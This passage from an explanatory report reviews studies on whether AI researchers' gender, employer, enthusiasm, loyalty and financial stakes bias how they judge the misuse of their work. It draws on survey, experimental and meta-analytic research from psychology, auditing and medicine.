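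Women's greater concern doesn't seem to come from knowing less. The gap between men and women is much wider among experts than among the American public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to be good for the country. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) also found that female scientists saw greater risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues did.

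A better explanation may be that people notice the harms that could affect them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry about AI. Men made up 91% of the respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey. If this explanation is right, a mostly male profession could overlook some harms even if nobody in it had a financial stake.

### Inside the leading laboratories

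"Industry" includes both a bank's data analyst and someone training one of the world's most advanced models. Field, Douglas and Krueger looked more closely at the second group in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four who had left such companies and nine academics.

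The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. Such systems might design better successors, which might design still better ones, until progress became too fast for people to follow, a hypothetical process called an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other danger worse. Misuse, for example, would worsen because criminals would get more capable tools before anyone had prepared for them.

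Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Most participants with little concern about the risk were academics. So, on the whole, the people with the most obvious financial stake in AI took the risk more seriously.

Participants on both sides offered explanations:

- **Culture.** A professor described scepticism as a habit of academic life, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said that their leaders encourage such discussions.
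- **Experience.** A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched the systems improve for years while one objection after another proved false.
- **Incentives.** Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. A company researcher thought that academics kept quiet for fear of losing funding.
- **Who joins.** Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the laboratories.

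An incentive can also make a danger look larger, as the point about investors shows. An AI system that could automate research would be both very dangerous and very valuable, so a company researcher who believes in the value has reason to believe in the danger. Fraud is different because helping swindlers only makes a chatbot a worse product. Financial interest might therefore lead the same researcher to exaggerate the danger of an intelligence explosion and underestimate the danger of fraud. Field and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason not to take concern about extreme scenarios as proof that a researcher judges everyday misuse fairly.

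Some academics may be withholding their concerns to avoid ridicule. Others may overlook the harms, as one interview suggests: a doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. In either case, a researcher without shares in an AI company could still underweight a harm.

This is weak evidence for a general difference between companies and universities. Of the 182 people invited, 157 did not take part. Ten of the participants came through other participants' recommendations or through contacts made in a training programme for AI safety research, and many of the rest had published on related subjects. The four former company researchers had worked inside companies but were no longer paid by them, so their views might have helped to separate the effect of experience from that of incentive. But those views were mixed on the path to automated research, and four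 people are too few to support a conclusion.

### Familiarity with safety research

Some researchers may see little danger because they don't know the arguments for it. Field asked his 111 respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. For example, 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

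Safety researchers differed from everyone else far more than industry researchers differed from university researchers. On the five-point scale, safety researchers rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.57 on average, while other academics rated it at 3.27.

Field concludes that better communication about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and even about ten people who both know the vocabulary and share the concern can create a correlation. Knowing a subject's terms also doesn't show that its claims are correct.

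A larger sample gives the idea only weak support. Zhang and colleagues analyzed answers from 284 researchers, who rated their familiarity with AI safety on a five-step scale and the priority they would give to safety research on a scale from −2 to 2. Each step up in familiarity was associated with a rise of only 0.10 in priority, which the team could not distinguish from no relationship after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers more familiar with AI safety were, however, more supportive of discussing a paper's ethical implications before publication. Familiarity may affect what researchers are willing to do about a risk more than how large they think it is.

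Most of the concepts in Field's survey also concern AI systems that escape human control. Ruth doesn't need to have heard of instrumental convergence to realise that a criminal could download her flaw-finding tool.

### Nanotechnology

Specialists in a new technology can also be the first to notice some of its risks. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a useful comparison because researchers surveyed its scientists while most of the public still knew little about it. Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (*Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, 2007) asked 375 members of the public and 46 experts to rate a range of applications, and the public saw more risk in them than the experts did.

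In *Scientists Worry about Some Risks More than the Public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) compared 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 American adults. The scientists worried more about some risks and less about others. About 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about new health problems, and 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about new kinds of pollution. The public worried more about job losses and privacy.

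The scientists were more concerned about what the particles might do in a body or a river, which is close to their expertise, while the public was more concerned about what employers and governments might do with the technology. If AI researchers followed the same pattern, they would be good at spotting technical failures and worse at foreseeing misuse, which depends on what other people want. The surveys of AI researchers don't show this pattern for misuse in general, though it would fit with how vague many of their written answers about misuse are.

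### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a different link between closeness and confidence. The people who worked out a missile's accuracy were fairly uncertain about it, because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the figures. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were the most confident. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons were very uncertain. This pattern is called the "certainty trough" because uncertainty falls and then rises with distance from the work.

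If the idea holds for Ruth's tool, the manager who sells it would be more likely than Ruth to underestimate the danger, because Ruth remembers the tests she skipped and the manager has seen only a summary of the results. A survey of people like Ruth would miss this, even though the manager may decide whether to release the tool.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie's work and conclude that there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI, saying that their results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment". Their published results don't establish this, which would require comparing how certain people are when they are closer to the technology and further away. They asked how much each person's job involves AI, and 75% answered "mostly" and 20% "somewhat", but they report no comparison of certainty between these groups.

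The answers show that researchers disagree with one another, but not how uncertain each of them is. If 50 researchers were sure that a disaster would happen and 50 were sure that it wouldn't, the group would be evenly split but nobody in it would be uncertain. When the team asked whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither, but these figures don't show how firmly anyone holds their view.

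Other evidence is mixed. When asked about training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. This shows more uncertainty among people far from the technology, but MacKenzie's distant group consisted of critics and rivals, not people who had never considered the question. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies were more convinced than academics that they could see where the technology was going, which fits MacKenzie's idea poorly. But those researchers are also committed to their companies' programmes, and each may rely on results that hundreds of colleagues produced. A scientist in a large laboratory can therefore belong to MacKenzie's uncertain group for her own experiment and to his confident group for the rest of the laboratory's work.

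## Does liking a technology make it look safer?

Liking a technology probably does make it look safer, at least a little. In experiments, people who read only about a technology's benefits then rate its risks slightly lower. But the participants were students and people recruited online, and they judged technologies such as nuclear power, which they had no part in making. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI researchers.

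Unlike an employer's incentives, enthusiasm could bias even the unpaid programmer who improves Ruth's tool at weekends.

### One feeling, two answers

The idea came from surveys in which people rated a long list of technologies and activities. They tended to see little benefit in whatever they considered risky. For example, they rated smoking and food additives as dangerous and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as useful and not very dangerous. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that this pattern was robust and depended on how favourably a person viewed each item overall.

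The pattern is odd because risk and benefit are different, and in reality they should, if anything, rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that a very useful activity may be safe or dangerous, but society tends to forbid activities that are both dangerous and useless.

They explained the pattern with the affect heuristic. "Affect" here means a sense that something is good or bad. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) write in *The affect heuristic* that this sense arises quickly and sometimes without awareness. Suppose someone asks Ruth how risky her flaw-finding tool is. To answer properly, she would have to think about criminals, their skills and their targets. It is easier to consult her warm feeling about the tool and answer "not very". If the next question is how useful the tool is, she can consult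 the same feeling and answer "very". She has given both answers without examining the evidence for either, and she has underestimated the harm. The heuristic also works in reverse, so a person who dislikes AI would see too much danger in it.

The survey pattern alone is weak evidence that liking a technology makes it look safer. In one of the two studies in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020), Swedish adults rated 64 activities, and the correlation between the activities' average risk and benefit ratings was −0.85. But the list ran from taking cocaine and shoplifting to reading and drinking water. People who think cocaine is dangerous and does little good aren't confusing risk with benefit, so an inverse relationship is to be expected on a list that includes forbidden activities.

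The study also tested whether people exaggerate the contrast between risk and benefit when they rate both. One group rated only risk and another rated only benefit, and the correlation was almost the same, at −0.86.

People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. A person asked how risky X-rays are may deliberately weigh the benefits against the risks and report the balance. That would produce an inverse relationship between judged risk and judged benefit through reasoning alone, without any influence from feelings.

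### The original experiments

Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test their explanation. In one, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds for each answer, with an on-screen countdown, and the rest had no time limit. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to think, the link between risk and benefit ratings should be stronger in the hurried group.

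The negative correlation was stronger under time pressure, but not by much. Leaving out two extreme items (cigarettes and solar power), the average student's correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about one time in 20. The gap was much larger for alcohol, where the correlation across students was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction for 19 of the 23 items. A researcher facing a paper deadline is also under time pressure, but has more than five seconds to think about misuse.

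The other experiment is more relevant to enthusiasm. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student was randomly assigned texts that described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, described nuclear power's almost unlimited supply and the freedom it offers from imported oil, without mentioning safety. A student who judged risk separately from benefit would have no reason to change her risk rating after reading it.

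When a text addressed only a technology's risks or only its benefits, the average rating for the other usually moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text described no benefits. Individual students' ratings followed this pattern less consistently. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise did not change.

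### A larger replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publicly registering their plans. For each text, the table shows the change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating that the text did not address.

| Text described | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
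|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. Reading about high benefits made people see less risk, but reading about low benefits did not make them see more. Risk ratings fell slightly in the low-benefit group too, so part of the larger fall in the high-benefit group may come from rating the same thing twice. The two randomly assigned groups differed by 0.48 points, about 5% of the scale's range.

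That effect is small and hard to translate into a decision. Ruth should put the chance of an attack at 2%. She would release her tool if she put it below 1.2%, because the expected harm, out of a possible $500 million, would then be less than the $6 million benefit. Nobody knows whether half a point on a ten-point scale corresponds to a change of that size.

Efendic and colleagues stress that neither their replication nor the original study directly shows that feelings cause the effect. Someone who reads that a country relies heavily on a power source might infer that it isn't dangerous. Or people may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" little more than "good". In either case, news about benefits would lower risk ratings even among people who had no feelings about the technology.

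The link can also be weak when people judge something they might gain from. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey about unlawful file-sharing, found that people who saw more benefit tended to see less legal risk, but the correlations were only −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. Perceived benefit accounted for 2% to 4% of the variation in perceived risk.

### Do expertise and careful thought protect people?

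AI researchers know far more about AI than an average student knows about nuclear power, but whether this keeps them from judging a technology safer because they like it may depend on how well the harm is understood. *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits* (Sokolowska and Sleboda, 2015) compared experts and laypeople in four studies of hazards ranging from investments to stem cell research. When science understood the consequences well, technical expertise helped people avoid the simple pattern of seeing less risk where they saw more benefit. Expertise didn't help in this way with new and poorly understood hazards such as stem cell research. The misuse of AI seems closer to these hazards, since systematic data on it are scarce.

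In the same studies, feelings influenced people's general judgements of a hazard but not their judgements of specific risks and benefits. So Ruth may do better to ask whether a criminal could use her tool to break into a hospital's computers than to ask whether the tool is "risky".

*The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021) reports that other research on expertise has given mixed results. A more direct test would have the same specialists judge technologies inside and outside their own field. But most specialists know their own field better and like it more, so the comparison would mix the effects of knowledge and enthusiasm.

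It is also unclear whether careful thinkers do better. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 students three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Students who avoided those answers more often showed a weaker link between their judgments of risk and benefit, even after controlling for general intelligence, but 41 people are too few to settle the question.

Sleboda and Lagerkvist surveyed 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including vaccines and pesticides. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, those who saw more benefit to humans in a technology tended to see less harm (correlations from −0.39 to −0.60), while among people who dislike hard thinking, they tended to see more harm (+0.34 to +0.44). This was nearly the opposite of the researchers' prediction that people who enjoy hard thinking would judge risk and benefit separately.

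The positive correlations may partly reflect careless answers. The questionnaire on thinking had 30 statements, 12 in favour of it and 18 against. Someone who ticked "agree" every time would score (12 × 4) + (18 × 2), or 84, which is below the cut-off of about 87.5 and would put them in the group that dislikes thinking. The same person might well tick similar numbers for harm and benefit. But this doesn't explain the inverse pattern among people who enjoy thinking, as most researchers presumably do. Keen thinkers may use their skill to defend a view they already hold, which would be motivated reasoning. Or feelings may matter less than the heuristic suggests, since the pattern appeared even among keen thinkers with a neutral attitude to the technology.

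### Inventors who carried on

People may feel more strongly about something they have made than about natural gas. The best-known evidence comes from Thomas Åstebro's research on independent inventors, who develop their own ideas outside a company. *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003) followed 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. About 60% of those lost money, so only around 30, less than 3% of the total, reached the market without making a loss.

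Many inventors carry on after being told that their chances are poor. Åstebro surveyed 780 Canadian inventors for *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), according to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*. After being advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on their projects and 51% kept spending time, even though the advice was a good predictor of failure. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered. For example, inventors who had already spent $10,000 went on to spend another $10,000. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (2004), Adomdza also found that the more time inventors had put into a project, the more likely they were to disregard expert advice.

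This looks like the effect of attachment, but inventors who were more determined from the start may have put in more hours. Some may also persist knowing they will probably lose money, because they have a small chance of a fortune. Six of the 75 inventions that reached the market returned over 1,400%.

More importantly, these studies measured the money and time that inventors spent in the hope of success, not what they thought their products could do to other people. An inventor can be too optimistic about success without underestimating harm to others.

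Suppose Ruth wrongly expects twice as many defenders to use her tool, and so puts the benefit at $12 million instead of $6 million. She still correctly puts the expected harm at $10 million. She releases the tool because she overestimated its benefit, not because she underweighted its harm. If anything, optimism about the tool's success should make her more worried about misuse, because a popular tool will probably also reach more criminals. If she doubled her estimate of the chance of an attack to 4%, the expected harm would be $20 million, and she would not release the tool.

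An inventor's optimism would lead her to underestimate the harm only if it also affected how she saw the danger, as the affect heuristic predicts. This could happen through an illusion of control, the belief that one can influence events beyond one's power. Adomdza found that this illusion, like optimism, helped explain why inventors carried on. An inventor who thinks she can make customers buy her product might also think she can stop criminals from using it, though that is a guess.

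### Testing AI researchers

No published experiment appears to have changed how much AI researchers like a system and then measured how likely they think misuse is. The existing evidence comes from surveys. For example, Brauner and colleagues found that AI experts see less risk and more benefit in AI than the public does. A survey can't show whether liking AI leads researchers to see less risk or the reverse.

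An experiment could separate the two. Several hundred researchers could read the same technical description of a tool like Ruth's, with a randomly chosen half also reading a paragraph about its benefits. Everyone would then estimate how likely criminals are to use the tool in a serious attack.

The paragraph praising the tool would need careful wording, because the benefits of a dual-use tool often affect its dangers. If researchers read that defenders had already used the tool to repair thousands of flaws, they would have good reason to lower their estimates of misuse, since criminals would have fewer flaws left to exploit. Praising the tool's speed, low price and ease of use would be a better test. Those qualities help criminals too, so a researcher who reasoned carefully should raise her estimate or leave it alone. If the researchers who read this praise gave lower estimates than the others,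 it would be hard to attribute the result to sound reasoning about misuse.

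## Does having a stake in the outcome bend judgement?

In experiments, people with a stake in a conclusion tend to interpret the evidence in its favour, and they notice only part of this bias. Selection can't explain the effect, because it appears even when experimenters assign the stakes at random. Being on somebody's side seems to matter at least as much as being paid. Nobody has yet shown that such stakes change what AI researchers report about harms.

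### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews the psychological research and proposes that people who want a certain conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. In this account, the case is still biased because they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and don't notice that they would have recalled other facts if they had wanted a different one.

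Suppose Ruth wants to release her flaw-finding tool. She remembers that similar tools are already online and that most criminals get in with stolen passwords. Both may be true. If a rival had built the tool, she might have remembered a hospital that attackers shut down through an unrepaired flaw. Ruth hasn't lied, and each step of her reasoning would hold up if checked. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from earlier psychologists. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) make a similar argument about accountants in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They use the term "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

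In Kunda's account, people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and strong contrary evidence often forces them to accept unwelcome conclusions. Motivated reasoning should therefore affect judgement most where evidence is thin, as it is for most misuse of AI.

A wish to be accurate can work against the bias. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more thoroughly and made fewer common errors. In two of them, the expectation made no difference if people were told only after they had seen the evidence, just before they gave their answer.

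Critics in the 1970s objected that people can reach self-serving conclusions because of their past experience, without being swayed by what they want. An engineer who has released ten tools without incident has good reason to expect the eleventh to be safe, whether or not she hopes so. Randomly assigning who has a stake in the outcome deals with this objection, because the groups with and without a stake then have the same past experience on average.

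### Plaintiffs and defendants

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran a well-known series of such experiments. Participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the plaintiff demanded $100,000. They read the same case file and tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the defendant had to pay the plaintiff whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same file.

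*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) lists the results of several of these experiments. In one with 160 participants, those on the plaintiff's side named a fair settlement $17,710 higher than those on the defendant's side, and expected the judge to award $14,527 more. Bargaining could explain why the two sides called different settlements fair, but not why they would also misjudge what the judge had already decided.

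*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) looked for a way to remove the bias, using 98 business students in 49 pairs. Their grades in a negotiation class depended on how well they did, and they earned a reward for guessing the judge's award accurately. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs guessed an average of $21,783 more than their opposing defendants. When everyone first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676, which chance could easily produce, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

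In earlier work the team had simply told people about the bias, and this had no effect. Participants expected the bias in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So a lecture on motivated reasoning might help Ruth less than having to write down three ways a criminal could use her tool.

In a 1995 experiment, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others learned afterwards. Those who knew beforehand disagreed much more, so much of the bias must arise during the reading. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Pairs who knew their roles beforehand again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and one statistical analysis of the new data favoured no effect. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' figures, the effect on judgements of fairness was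 about 59% of its original size, and the effect on predictions of the award was about 42%. The direction of the result looks fairly secure, but the early experiments probably exaggerated its size.

### Debaters

Business students in mock lawsuits may be easier to sway than people with much more practice at arguing, so the study by Schwardmann and colleagues of debaters at four international competitions is a useful comparison. The organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and the debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked 473 of them questions such as how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. Accurate answers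 improved the chance of a cash prize.

After only fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters rated facts that helped their own side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. But they were not clearly more generous to a charity that supported their side.

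An hour of hearing the opposing arguments narrowed the factual gap only to 5 points, and most of that gap remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Debaters with more experience than average showed less than half the factual bias of the others, but just as much misplaced confidence. The bias was known among debaters, since the competition judges predicted it fairly well.

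The effect was only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. A neutral person who thinks a claim is 50% likely would move to about 53.5% if she had to argue for it, which raises the odds by about 15%. If Ruth's stake lowered the odds of an attack in her mind by the same proportion, her estimate would fall from 2% to about 1.7%, still above the 1.2% below which she would release the tool. This is a rough guide, since nobody has tested whether the bias works the same way on small probabilities. But it suggests that a bias of this size would matter mainly in close decisions, or if it built up over years instead of 15 minutes.

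The debaters' bias may come partly from how they prepared, as well as from wanting to win. They spent their preparation time collecting arguments for one side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this partly explains the shift in their beliefs. Someone with no wish to win could make the same mistake if she forgot that she had only looked for arguments on one side. A researcher who spends months writing grant proposals about the benefits of her work is in a similar position.

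### Auditors and agents

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors and the public, but the companies choose and pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases to which the rules gave no clear answer. They told half to imagine that the firm had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the firm approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 27. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the imagined client, but not by enough to rule out chance.

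No money depended on these answers. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had the words "independence and bias" in its title.

To separate the effect of money from that of loyalty, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with members of the public, 112 in each. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated the price of a company. The agents also gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to that of a panel of finance professors, which was $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

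Some agents earned a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some whatever the client chose to give them afterwards. How they were paid made no clear difference to their private valuations. Agents on a flat fee were also biased, even though they gained nothing by favouring their client in private and lost the bonus if their valuations strayed too far. However, each group had fewer than 20 agents, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of money, and the sums were only a few dollars.

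The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. On average, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates come to about $1 million, but the actual gap between the two groups' valuations was $7.8 million.

If loyalty biases people as strongly as these results suggest, a rule against owning shares would leave much of the problem in place. Ruth could give up every financial interest in her tool and still have the job of arguing for it. This may also help explain why surveys of AI researchers find only small differences by employer, since professors are as loyal to their own projects as company engineers are.

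### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a conclusion by not looking for evidence against it. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this with a game. A player chooses between $6 and $5 for herself, and her choice also decides what a stranger gets. In one version, taking $6 leaves the stranger with $1, while taking $5 gives the stranger $5. In the other, the stranger's payments are swapped, so $6 is better for both of them.

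When players knew they were in the first version, 74% gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get $5. Other players didn't know which version they were in but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% of them didn't click. Of all the players in this second group who were in fact in the first version, only 38% gave up the dollar. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations.

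*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, with 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided learning how their choice would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters simply provided the information. If the participants who chose to learn acted as they would have if simply told, the whole drop comes from the 40% who didn't, and their rate of altruistic choices fell by 39 points (15.6 ÷ 0.40). On that assumption, roughly two in five of the people who avoided the information would have chosen altruistically if they had been told.

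A person who avoids a question usually suspects that she won't like the answer, even if others think she has overlooked it. Suppose a colleague offers to spend an afternoon testing what a criminal could do with Ruth's tool, and Ruth says she is too busy. She would also turn down an optional safety course or a voluntary review, but a report sent to her without her asking might reach her.

Ignorance is often more excusable in research than in the game. A player can learn the truth with one click, whereas a serious study of misuse can take months and still be inconclusive, so a researcher may have good reasons not to do one. The experiments show that many people use an excuse not to know when they have one, but not how often AI researchers do.

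### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling they have broken their own moral standards. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways of doing it.

| Bandura's term | What Ruth might tell herself |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | The tool will make the internet safer for everyone. |
| Euphemistic labelling | It is a testing kit, and nobody calls a testing kit a weapon. |
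| Advantageous comparison | Worse tools are already online. |
| Displacement of responsibility | My manager approved the release. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Forty people worked on this. |
| Distorting the consequences | An attack wouldn't do much damage. |
| Dehumanisation | The targets are just machines and account numbers. |
| Attribution of blame | People who don't update their software have only themselves to blame. |

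Distorting the consequences is a way of underestimating a harm. Most of the others are closer to discounting, because Ruth could tell herself these things while correctly estimating the chance of an attack and the harm it would do.

The list is easy to misuse against researchers, because some of these statements may be true. If worse tools really are online, Ruth's adds little risk, and she ought to take that into account. Von Csefalvay's argument that the world already has enough chemical weapons is an advantageous comparison, but also a serious argument about risk. Such statements in an interview therefore don't show that the speaker's judgement is biased. Inconsistency is a better sign of bias. If Ruth tells a safety reviewer that anybody could get the same results from existing tools, and tells investors the same week that no other tool comes close, at least one of those statements reflects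 her interests more than the facts about the tool.

### Drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsors affect published research. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, published by Cochrane, examined papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were more likely to report that the treatment worked (risk ratio 1.27) and to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34). The second ratio means that if 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, one would expect about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies to do so.

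The review was inconclusive on reported harms, which are closer to the question about AI researchers. Only four papers had the necessary data. They gave a risk ratio of 1.37, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have been anywhere from somewhat less likely to much more likely than others to make a treatment look safe.

These comparisons are observational. Companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. A sponsor can also shape the published record without influencing anyone's judgement, for instance by testing its drug against a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Trial registration is meant to prevent the second practice.

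There are also reasons to doubt that the pattern carries over to AI. A drug company wants to hear that its product works and does little harm, so the direction of any bias is easy to predict. In AI, stressing danger can also bring in money, as when a safety researcher applies for a grant or a company sells protection against AI-assisted attacks. Drug trials also have to count side effects, while a typical AI paper reports how well a system performs and doesn't measure misuse. Sponsorship would therefore be more likely to lead an AI paper to leave out misuse than to report a reassuring number about it.

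### Company money in AI research

Companies have a large and growing presence in AI research. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still over a third in 2024. Fewer than 3% of the papers came from companies alone, so most of the others with a company author were joint work with universities.

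Direct industry funding is less common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name their funders. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, so companies' influence on the field is larger than their share of papers.

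Universities also depend on companies in ways that acknowledgements don't show. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, read 100 papers from a major NLP conference in 2022 and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, nearly always one produced by a company. They also report that the most important works these papers cited came from industry at least three times as often as expected from industry's share of NLP papers. They put that share at 13.3% for 2022, but Bosten and Kleinberg counted 36% for the same year, and with the higher figure much of the excess disappears.

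None of these studies shows an effect on reported harms, because none measured it. Aitken and colleagues say that their results don't prove that industry has captured the field. Their sample would also have offered little to measure, because only three of the 100 papers were about ethics, two from universities and one from industry.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' papers before and after they join a company, which would largely avoid selection effects. But researchers who stopped discussing misuse after the move might still judge the risks the same way and be withholding their views because of the new employer's rules on what staff may publish.

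### Disclosure

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, doesn't require authors to declare their interests, and they propose a short statement or a checkbox. A checked box would add little for many papers, since Bosten and Kleinberg found the conflicts by reading the affiliations printed under the titles. Readers would learn more from a statement that also covered shares and consulting fees, which affiliations don't show.

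Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close gave them suggestions. Advisers who were paid more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average, and those who were paid more when the guesses were high suggested about $20. When advisers who gained from high guesses knew that the guessers would be told this, they suggested about $24. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and guessed higher than people whose advisers' pay was not disclosed.

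The researchers offered two explanations. An adviser who expects her listener to discount what she says may exaggerate to make up for it, and she may also feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. In a later dissertation, Cain examined which organisational settings make the problem better or worse. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had already applied the argument to auditing in a 2002 article. According to Martin's summary, they argued that investors can't accurately correct for a conflict that an auditor discloses, and that disclosure could increase the auditor's own bias.

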